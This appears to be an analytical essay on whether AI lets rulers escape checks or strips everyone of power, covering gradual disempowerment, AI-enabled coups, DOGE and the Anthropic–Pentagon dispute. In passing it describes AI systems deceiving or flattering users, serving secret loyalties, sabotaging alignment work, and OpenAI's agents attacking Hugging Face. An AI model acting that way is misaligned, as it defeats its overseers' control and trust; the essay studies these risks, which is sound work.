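Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, and those people can question or refuse orders. Soldiers also have families, so a ruler who badly harms the part of the population they come from risks the army overthrowing him or standing by while someone else does. Taxpayers have a similar but less obvious power, because states rely on most people paying without resistance.

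Suppose an unlawful order can go ahead only if twenty officials all do their part, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. Replacing some of them with obedient AI makes it much more likely that nobody refuses:

| Who carries out the order | Chance that nobody refuses |
| --- | --- |
| 20 officials | 12% |
| 10 officials and AI | 35% |
| 5 officials and AI | 59% |
| 20 loyalists, each with a 1% chance of refusing | 82% |

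Officials' ability to block an order by refusing weakens long before the last official leaves. These figures depend on the assumptions that officials decide independently and that one refusal stops the order. In practice, one refusal may encourage others, or a minister may sack the person who refused and ask somebody else.

The loyalists in the last row achieve more than the AI does in the other rows, so a government doesn't need AI to get obedience. But people who are both loyal and competent can be hard to find, and some change their minds. AI could be both obedient and competent, and a ruler could run as many copies as he could afford.

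Officials aren't always right to refuse orders. In 2015 a county clerk in Kentucky refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples after the Supreme Court had ruled that they could marry, whereas an automated system would have issued them. Elected governments can also fairly complain when officials quietly obstruct policies that people voted for. So automating an office can weaken a check on the government and still leave the public better off, depending on which orders its staff would have refused.

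Kulveit and colleagues list three reasons for governments to automate. Two of them, competition with other states and cheaper administration, are the kind of pressures that the agentless framing relies on. The third, "Enhanced Control", is a motive. AI systems that rulers can control won't build up power of their own, take bribes or "challenge authority based on personal convictions". Kulveit and colleagues expect this to appeal particularly to states that value stability and control above other things. The standard account of gradual disempowerment therefore already allows for aggrandizers, though its conclusion doesn't depend on them.

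### Governments that stop needing taxpayers

A government could also lose interest in its citizens without anyone wanting more control. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues write that citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and that the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the social elite loyal. They expect something similar if taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses its title as the term for this loss of incentive, and applies it to companies as well as states.

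Suppose a government takes 30% of whatever people earn. A school costs it 10 and raises the pupils' later earnings by 40, so the treasury gets back 12. Even a government that cared only about money would build the school. If AI did most of the work and the same school raised earnings by only 10, the treasury would get back 3 and lose 7 on each school. The government could then close schools to save money, even if no minister wanted citizens to be ignorant.

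This argument has some historical support. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for labour, taxes and military service. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that autocratic governments' investment in education in South Korea and Taiwan helped produce democracies two generations later.

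However, Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and still serves its citizens well. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its voters can demand schools whether or not the schools pay for themselves. Existing democracies might cope with AI revenue in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes matter less when a government loses little by ignoring them, but Norway's government hasn't tried to do so. The resource curse explains why a government could neglect its people without losing much, but it is weaker evidence that a government would. Drago and Laine don't think the outcome is inevitable either. They want stronger democratic institutions and AI that makes people more capable. They also want better defences against AI catastrophes, partly because fear of these leads people to call for centralised control.

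### Leaders who want obedience

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the best-known account of deliberate seizure of power in their April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need. A small group, possibly including an elected head of state, might then take or keep power with very little support. They want developers and governments to make sure AI systems won't help anyone do this, among other remedies.

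Both explanations predict fewer people in government, so falling staff numbers can't tell us which is right. They differ in other ways:

| | The government loses its reason to serve citizens | A leader uses AI to escape checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it starts | Once AI profits pay for the state | Once AI can replace people who might refuse |
| Which staff go first | Those whom machines can replace most cheaply | Auditors, prosecutors, police and soldiers, even if machines cost more |
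| Effect of a new leader | Small | Possibly large |
| Limits on what AI may do | Unwelcome if they are expensive | Unwelcome even if they cost nothing |

The intelligence curse can't yet explain much. The US federal government still gets about four-fifths of its revenue from taxes on people's incomes and payrolls, so it has as much financial reason as ever to want productive citizens. If it is already using AI to escape checks on its power, we need another explanation.

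Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Gultasli in *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding* that the most significant government uses of AI that researchers have studied are in criminal law, social control and national security. The state uses force in these areas, often without much openness. Huq thinks AI is shifting power from private actors to the state, but also making the state depend on a few companies, such as Amazon for computing and Palantir for prediction.

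This pattern fits governments wanting control better than it fits them wanting to save on their most expensive staff, but it is suggestive at best. Police and spies also hold huge amounts of data, which AI is good at sorting, and researchers may pay more attention to coercive uses than to routine ones, such as a tax office's chatbot.

### Federal staff cuts in 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that Elon Musk led in practice until May. About 300,000 people left the federal workforce that year, most of them by resigning or retiring, according to the Office of Personnel Management. DOGE used AI to look for cuts, so it is an obvious candidate for an example of a government automating to gain control.

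The automation that journalists found was fairly crude. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had used a language model to pick out contracts for the Department of Veterans Affairs to cancel. It marked more than 2,000 and sometimes gave made-up values, listing contracts worth as little as $35,000 at $34 million. The engineer said that nobody should simply do what his program recommended. A tool like this can help officials cancel contracts quickly, but it doesn't do the work of the employees who leave.

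In April 2025, Reuters described a use of AI closer to the aggrandizer model. Its sources said Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Musk's team was using AI to look for hostile remarks about Trump or Musk in staff communications. If that is true, the AI was being used to find people who might refuse orders rather than to replace them. The sources were anonymous and the agency denied the claim, so it is weak evidence.

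In November 2025 the head of the personnel office told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central organisation. Federal spending had risen despite the cuts. DOGE's cuts went far beyond what its software could do, and Block's may have too.

The administration was also expanding its power by means other than AI. In *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Carrier and Carothers (2025) examined Trump's first seven months back in office and concluded that his project fits the general model of executive aggrandizement. He dismissed seventeen inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government agencies. He also fired the heads of the offices that protect whistleblowers and oversee ethics rules, and made it easier to dismiss ordinary civil servants. In August he fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after it published weak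 employment figures.

A president can do all of this just by signing. This is the method in the last row of the example of the twenty officials, which is to replace people who might refuse with people who won't.

Carrier and Carothers compared the United States with Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Hungary, India, Poland and Turkey. They found that Trump had focused unusually heavily on dominating the executive branch. In Hungary, Orbán's two-thirds majority let him rewrite the constitution and move against the courts immediately. Trump had narrow majorities in Congress and a constitution that is very hard to amend, so his own officials were easier to control. He took weeks to make changes towards controlling government staff that took Orbán about a year. But the damage was less severe than in most of the other countries, because he had changed few laws and the main institutions remained in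 place.

On their account, the administration meets all four conditions of the test regardless of what DOGE's software could do. They also support the view that it had discretion, noting that Trump faced no major resistance in Congress that would have required an early power grab. His defenders would dispute that he weakened a legitimate check. They hold that the Constitution gives executive power to a president whom voters choose, so officials have no mandate to resist him. According to Huq, who finds this reading unpersuasive, the Supreme Court accepted it in *Trump v. Slaughter* and gave presidents virtually unlimited authority to remove officials. The argument is a serious defence of the right to dismiss people, but it does less to explain why a president would dismiss a statistician after bad news.

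AI's contribution in 2025 therefore looks small. DOGE may matter more for later automation, because an agency that has lost much of its staff has a reason to buy AI and fewer people to object to how the agency uses it.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a better case because it was mainly about AI. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI rather than a person decides to kill. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

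The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February 2026 between Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, and Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy spy on or sabotage American systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

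Amodei answered that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

The Pentagon's argument is a serious one. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut his budget, but Amodei is unelected. A private supplier that can veto lawful uses of a weapon holds a public power, and the next company to hold it may have worse motives. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on reserves control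 over lawful uses. The Pentagon also said that it did not intend to use Claude for either of the two purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

Anthropic replied that the law is not a sufficient limit. Amodei told the department that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, which Anthropic is well placed to judge as its maker.

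Even if the Pentagon is right about who should decide, that only justifies switching to another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help it do. The punishment went much further, and two courts have disagreed about the reason.

On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The judge accepted that the department can choose its suppliers, but found that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and wanted to make a public example of it. Part of the evidence was that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and that his department went on negotiating a contract afterwards. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

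On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under a different supply chain law, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the president and the Secretary of War "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". At a hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao had doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, criticised Hegseth's decision at that hearing and dissented from the September ruling.

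Because the two rulings concern different legal powers, Anthropic has defeated the broader penalties, but the military and its contractors still can't use Claude in the department's systems. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) thought it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

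The Pentagon didn't wait for the courts, and by September it was close to moving all its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic signed the White House Accord four days after losing the appeal.

On the four-part test, the department had discretion, since it could have ended the contract and done nothing more. It openly wanted control over how it used the technology, and it gained that control by switching suppliers. Whether it weakened a check is less clear, because the check was already weak. Anthropic's limits on the military version of Claude were only contract terms, and the company could neither see how the department used the model nor enforce the limits technically. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped government users from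 doing what they wanted, but the California judge traced one of these incidents, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the ordinary commercial version.

The penalties matter more than the lost contract because a government that tries to cut a company off from its customers can expect other suppliers to notice, much as a super PAC that spends millions against one legislator hopes other legislators will notice. The administration was acting as an aggrandizer if the California judge is right about the motive. But if the appeals court is right, the department was removing a supplier it couldn't rely on, and the narrower label at least looks more like ordinary purchasing.

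The case also shows that automation changes who can refuse. An analyst can refuse to spy on her neighbours, but if a model reads the messages, the decision passes to the company that trains it and the officials who write the contract. That gives a handful of companies some of the power that used to belong to thousands of officials. A company's refusal is also a fragile check, because the Pentagon needed only one willing competitor to get round it. Employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, and so did a group of retired senior officers.

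Congress could settle the matter better than either side. If it banned mass surveillance of Americans by AI, elected legislators would be setting the limit and it would bind every supplier, which would answer the Pentagon's objection. If an administration opposed such a law, its claim to object only to a company making the decision would be harder to believe.

### Rival states as an explanation

Governments, like firms, can say that a rival leaves them no choice. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind those that give more power to AI. Some American officials already think this way. Drago and Laine report that in 2024 the top recommendation of a congressional commission on China was a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend the label on Anthropic,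 partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's access to AI "during an active military conflict".

Competition explains autonomous weapons much better than it explains mass surveillance of Americans. If an enemy's drones choose their targets in a fraction of a second, an army that waits for a human decision may lose, so a government could have little choice about using autonomous weapons. Even then, it gains nothing by using a model that isn't reliable enough, which was Anthropic's objection. Mass surveillance might catch some foreign spies, but surveilling its own citizens less wouldn't make the United States lose a war to China.

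The Pentagon also said it had no plans for either use. If it meant this, competition can't have required it to remove the limits in February. It might have wanted control for a respectable reason, either to keep its options open for a future war or because it objected on principle to a supplier setting terms.

Competition explains the 2025 dismissals of inspectors general least well. Having inspectors general doesn't give foreign rivals an advantage over the United States, and a government that hides its own waste and fraud probably becomes weaker. The same reasoning applies to replacing auditors with an AI that reports only to the president. If a leader justified that change by citing China, the rivalry would be real but wouldn't require the change.

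## Whether the people who gain power would keep it

An aggrandizer gains power, whereas the gradual disempowerment thesis predicts that nearly everyone eventually loses it. The same person can do both at different times. Orbán was an aggrandizer even though he later lost an election, and an executive who used AI to escape every check in 2030 might control nothing by 2050. But if those who gained power kept it, the result would be power concentration, in which a small group holds most power, and Kulveit and colleagues would be wrong about the long-term outcome.

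### The case for a ruling few

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, thinks some people would probably stay in charge. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the gradual disempowerment paper, he argues that the convincing versions of its scenario either leave a few people in power or depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what its makers or users want.

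Davidson argues that if AI does all the work, people stop earning wages and, unless somebody pays the AIs, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AIs did earn wages, he expects competition to push those wages down to the cost of the computing power the AIs run on, leaving the AIs little to save. Governments could also tax AI earnings. Most people own little capital and could lose nearly all their economic power, but those who own most of the capital would not.

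Competition doesn't obviously change this. An owner who tells his AIs to make as much money as possible and never checks on them can compete with anyone and still own the proceeds. So Davidson sees no competitive reason for AIs to own capital themselves. The same objection applies to Critch's production web story.

Davidson accepts that governments may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, but he asks how this would remove the people at the top. He pictures a few dozen people in control of the leading states and AI companies. If their AI advisers were truthful, these people would learn that they were about to lose power and would have strong selfish reasons to prevent it. At worst, they could sit in a bunker while their AIs competed, then come out and take what the AIs had won.

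He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is "10X less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment, but he doesn't say how likely those are. If extreme power concentration had a 20% chance, for example, the chance of everyone losing power despite solved alignment would be about 2%.

In Davidson's account, elites may gain power without plotting to, by letting markets, competition and cultural change continue unchecked, which causes everyone else to lose influence. These elites could have acted otherwise, and they gain control, but they don't meet the four-part test's condition on aim. So even if a handful of people end up ruling the world, that alone won't prove that they were aggrandizers.

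### Leaders who serve their institutions

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that everyone could lose power even if AI were aligned in the ordinary sense of doing what its developer wants and handling conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agreed that the argument would depend on misalignment if "aligned" meant something much more demanding, such as doing what humanity would want after full reflection. So they disagree partly about what "aligned" means. But Davidson answered that even ordinary alignment would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

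They also disagree about who controls an institution. Kulveit thinks it is a mistake to picture states and large companies as controlled by a few dozen people, because the person nominally in charge is often "more a servant of the entity". For instance, a chief executive who loses interest in growth may soon lose his job. Kulveit expects institutions to have AIs that serve the institution's interests rather than its head's.

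He sees two possibilities for a government. If its AIs are loyal to the state in general, officials will end up approving decisions they no longer make. If the AIs are loyal to the president personally, a republic will turn into a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see the danger and change the AIs' goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

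Leaders might need the approval of other officials to change the goals of a government's AI, and those officials might refuse. It is harder to explain why an AI that followed a democratic constitution would ignore the citizens. Kulveit's argument works only if the AI serves the goals the institution pursues in practice, such as defending its budget, rather than the purpose stated in its founding documents.

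The OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman supports Kulveit's doubts about formal power. However, Altman and the employees held the power that the board lacked, so humans still had it.

The same problem affects Kulveit's warning about property. Owners depend on a state to enforce their rights, and he thinks they will depend on it more as wages disappear. Davidson replied that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, which she couldn't do in a fully automated economy. Still, if a government seizes the shares of AI companies, officials gain what the owners lose, so some people would still be in charge, even though most people would be no better off.

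Kulveit's argument about culture doesn't have this problem. He thinks people with almost no money can change what the rich want, and gives the example of anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing debate in the United States and even Elon Musk's views. AIs that owned nothing might similarly persuade owners to hand over control. Davidson answered that people would own the AIs that produce the culture. But an owner who publishes whatever attracts the most attention may not care what it teaches the audience, and that audience could include other owners.

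Whether these people would keep power also depends on what counts as keeping it. Davidson doesn't regard handing decisions to aligned AI as a loss, because the AI could make better decisions than people do and leave them more in control of what happens to them. He compares human decision-makers to a ten-year-old in charge of big choices. A reasonable test is whether the AI would change course if its owner told it to. By this test, an owner who never gives orders can still have power, but he has lost it if his orders would no longer make any difference, even if he likes the results.

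### How kings lost their power

Kulveit uses Britain to show that formal power can become empty. Officials there do many things in the name of a king who has little say in them. The tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that began collecting customs around the thirteenth century, when the king had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the money.

One commenter objected that kings hadn't lost power through a smooth, unnoticed process. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed in 1649. His son regained the throne but had to accept more limits, and James II lost it after another clash with Parliament. Then the French executed Louis XVI. After that, the commenter wrote, British monarchs wisely gave up their remaining powers when Parliament asked. On this reading, the equivalent would be AIs overthrowing some governments by force and the others then surrendering,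 which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

The commenter is right about the history, which considerably weakens Kulveit's example. Someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, as Kulveit says, but British monarchs gave up their power to opponents who had shown they could take it. Anyone who expects today's leaders to lose power in the same way needs to explain who would be strong enough to threaten them.

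Another commenter offered a different explanation. Medieval kings depended on powerful lords, who tolerated them because a royal court could settle the lords' disputes with less bloodshed. As kings gained the absolute power they had long claimed, this reason for having a king disappeared. An aggrandizer who stops depending on other people may likewise leave them with no reason to support him, though this matters less if AI can do what his supporters did.

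The first commenter acknowledged that persuasion also played a part. Aristocrats read commoners such as Voltaire, and some sincerely came to believe that the people should have more power. He doubted that AIs would win over their owners so easily. The French court tolerated Voltaire's opinions because few people were as witty, whereas AI could make it easy for every side to produce witty content. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of the content, it might be about as engaging as the rest.

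The English aristocracy is a more peaceful example. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that before the Industrial Revolution the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. Matthew Barnett had made a similar comparison in a comment on the paper that January, but added that people don't generally think the aristocracy's decline was a bad thing.

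The aristocrats missed out because most of the new wealth came from factories, which other people owned. In an AI economy, the owners of AI would be in the factory owners' position. So the example is much more of a warning to people whose wealth is in farmland or office buildings than to the shareholders of an AI developer.

In all these cases, the old rulers lost power to other people. Kings lost it to parliaments and ministers, and landowners lost it to manufacturers. So many rulers have lost power, but no society has ended up without human rulers. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that this is to be expected, since until now only people could have taken over.

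Duvenaud is tentative about how the owners would lose out. He expects a long and comfortable period in which people live in luxury apartments while the machine economy grows. The danger comes later, when land or energy becomes scarce again. By then, whoever runs the government or the rest of the economy might think it decadent for a few dozen people to occupy an acre that could support millions of virtual beings. An economy that doubled every three years would be about a thousand times larger after thirty, so this needn't take centuries. But Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep collecting a small share of the wealth forever.

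### Whether a few leaders could agree

Davidson thinks leaders who saw the danger could coordinate fairly easily. There are few leading states and few large AI companies, and governments can regulate the companies. Leaders would also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who cheated would face the consequences later.

Repetition helps because a leader who cheats loses the other's cooperation in later years. Suppose two leaders agree to keep their AIs under close supervision, which is worth 3 a year to each. A leader who secretly drops the supervision gets 5 that year, but the other then drops it too, and both get 1 a year after that. Cheating therefore gains him 2 once and loses him 2 in every later year, so he should keep the agreement if he cares about each year at least half as much as the year before.

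However, repeated dealings encourage cooperation only if the cheated leader can retaliate. If one year without supervision gives the cheat a permanent lead, he gets his 5 and need not fear retaliation. Repeated dealings are therefore a good reason to expect cooperation when AI improves steadily, but a poor one when a small lead can quickly become decisive.

Leaders may also care little about the distant future. Another of the paper's authors imagined a leader accepting a deal that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets his AI act without constraint. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others to do the same, because leaders need power now to have any later. The same author pointed out that leaders who would all gain from cooperating can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

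Davidson thought the story about the hundred-year deal assumed misalignment, since a leader with aligned AI could leave his power to an AI that represented his interests. The co-author denied this, but said he worried mainly about a large trade-off between safety and performance. People might know how to build aligned AI and still not use it, because it would put them at a disadvantage.

How bad this would be depends on whether leaders pay for safety once or continually. Suppose a cautious group and a reckless group start with equal resources. This is the cautious group's share later on, using the same growth formula as for automating firms:

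| What caution costs | Share after 10 years | Share after 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of the group's resources, once | 47% | 47% |
| Ten percentage points of growth every year | 27% | 5% |

Davidson is right that cautious people keep most of their power if caution sets them back only once. If it keeps setting them back, they lose nearly all of it, though this takes decades. OpenAI, for example, continually uses extra computing power to monitor its models. Better methods could reduce the amount needed, and a rule requiring all developers to monitor their models would remove most of the disadvantage.

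### Davidson's best case for the other side

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the leading companies' models. The AIs don't seek power, but they are misaligned enough to divert more than 99% of what they produce to their own worthless projects. People use them anyway, because anyone who doesn't will fall behind.

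To feel better about this, people come to believe that AIs deserve the resources, that AIs ought to succeed humanity, or that nobody needs to care what happens in twenty years. They also prefer AIs that flatter them, so companies stop selling AIs that tell the truth about where things are heading. Some people still object, but they start fewer AI companies and control a shrinking share of the wealth.

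In this version, hundreds of people would have to coordinate, partly because democratic checks divide decisions among many officials. They aren't about to die, so they have less reason to act. They also can't verify one another's promises. Verifying them would require one country's AI to inspect another's training data and code, but the second country won't admit an AI it hasn't itself verified.

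If any one person can spoil an agreement, it is much less likely to hold among many people than among a few. If each person has a 98% chance of keeping it, 24 people will all do so about 62% of the time, but 300 people will do so only about 0.2% of the time. This exaggerates the difficulty, since most agreements can survive one cheat. But it suggests that aggrandizers might make the loss of all human control less likely if they concentrate power, because fewer people would have to agree.

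Davidson found a version with fully aligned AI more convincing than he had expected. In that version, companies could build truthful AI but choose not to sell it, then deceive themselves about the choice until even their owners had no honest adviser. He still thought this unlikely, because AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and this may carry over to other subjects. Employees would also want honest AI for themselves.

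He doubted that culture would change so much, because it often changes when an older generation dies, and in this future people might live indefinitely. One of the paper's authors replied that old people lose most of their influence long before they die, when they stop working and become isolated. The paper predicts that almost everyone will lose influence in the same way.

Davidson's story requires AIs to spend years being neither well aligned nor trying to take over. His best objection to it is that companies could set millions of these AIs to work on alignment. Their successors should be better aligned if they did this work honestly, and if they sabotaged it, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. The in-between state could still last for years if alignment gets harder as AI becomes more capable.

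### Hadshar's three routes to concentrated power

Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile that 80,000 Hours updated in December 2025, explains how a small group could reach the position that Davidson expects it to keep. She describes three routes:

- Power grabs, in which people use AI to seize an existing institution. An executive might sell a government military AI that is secretly loyal to him, for example.
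- Economic forces, which could make a company or country rich enough to influence or ignore existing institutions.
- Damage to public understanding, which she calls epistemic interference. People can't resist something they don't know is happening.

The third route can be deliberate, as when a company hides what its AI can do or uses it to manipulate legislators. It can also be unintentional, as when events move too fast to follow or nobody notices that training has biased an AI adviser towards its maker.

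Each route makes the others easier. Wealth buys political influence, which helps with a power grab. Control of a government or a leading company brings more wealth and control over information. Confused citizens are less likely to stop any of this. Hadshar said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that she and Davidson disagree about how central power grabs are, and that she gives more weight to money and public understanding than he does.

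Her profile includes an invented scenario in which a company, Apex AI, automates its own research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of nine. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives of Apex and its merger partner could seize control openly, but they don't need to, because their AIs steer every major decision.

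Elections might continue in such a world. In the interview, Hadshar imagined parties using biased AI to choose candidates, who then compete to offer voters the most generous benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. These oligarchs wouldn't have to change electoral laws, as Fidesz did to weaken Hungary's elections as a check on its power.

She gives other reasons to think that concentrated power could last, besides the weakness of strikes and uprisings against machines. AIs could go on enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator dies. A single world power would also have no foreign enemies to fear.

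All of this depends on the AIs continuing to obey. The executives in the Apex scenario rely on their systems to draft proposals, assess options and decide what information reaches the rest of the council. If those systems gradually stopped serving them, the executives might be the last to learn of it, since they would have few other sources of information. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that power concentrated in people is not cleanly distinct from power concentrated in AIs, and that many scenarios involve some of both.

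### Gaining power first and losing it later

The two sides' arguments can be combined into an account in which some people first deliberately use AI to gather power and then lose control of it.

| | Gathering power | Losing control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it requires | People who aim at more control, AI that can replace those who might refuse, and checks too weak to stop them | Decisions that the winners can't reverse, because their AI is misaligned or serves an institution instead, or because rivals make supervision too costly |
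| What would count against it | The best AI spreads widely, courts and voters keep overruling the most powerful actors, or power concentrates without anyone seeking it | Leaders can still redirect their AIs, closely supervised organisations keep up with the rest, and rivals make agreements and keep them |

People who succeed in gathering power could lose it as a result. A ruler who replaces his auditors and officers with AI gets rid of people who might disobey him, but those people might also have warned him if the AI disobeyed. In the example of the twenty officials, full automation would also leave nobody to carry out the ruler's orders if the AI refused.

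But if one person or company defeated all its rivals, competition would no longer force it to cut back on supervision. It could then lose control only if its AIs were misaligned, if they served the organisation rather than its head, or if it handed power over willingly. Competition alone could disempower everyone only if several winners remained rivals, and Davidson's argument about coordination would then apply to them.

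Recent events provide more evidence about how people gain power than about whether they would lose it. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is some evidence that developers can't always make their AIs obey. But OpenAI could still stop its training runs, and did, whereas the later stage of disempowerment requires a loss of power that the people in charge can't undo.

Duvenaud's expectations are closer to this account than the debate might suggest. He told Wiblin that in the most likely future, gradual disempowerment is partly under way when alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. Davidson also takes misaligned AI seriously, so neither would be surprised if a small elite gained power and then lost it to AI. They disagree about whether the elite could lose power to AIs that did what they were told.

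If ambitious people believed the two-stage account, fewer of them might try to gather power. 80,000 Hours suggests that fear of misalignment could make people less willing to use AI for a power grab, because the AI might act against them. But someone who expects a rival to try anyway may take the risk, much as OpenAI's founders wanted AGI partly to keep it from Demis Hassabis.
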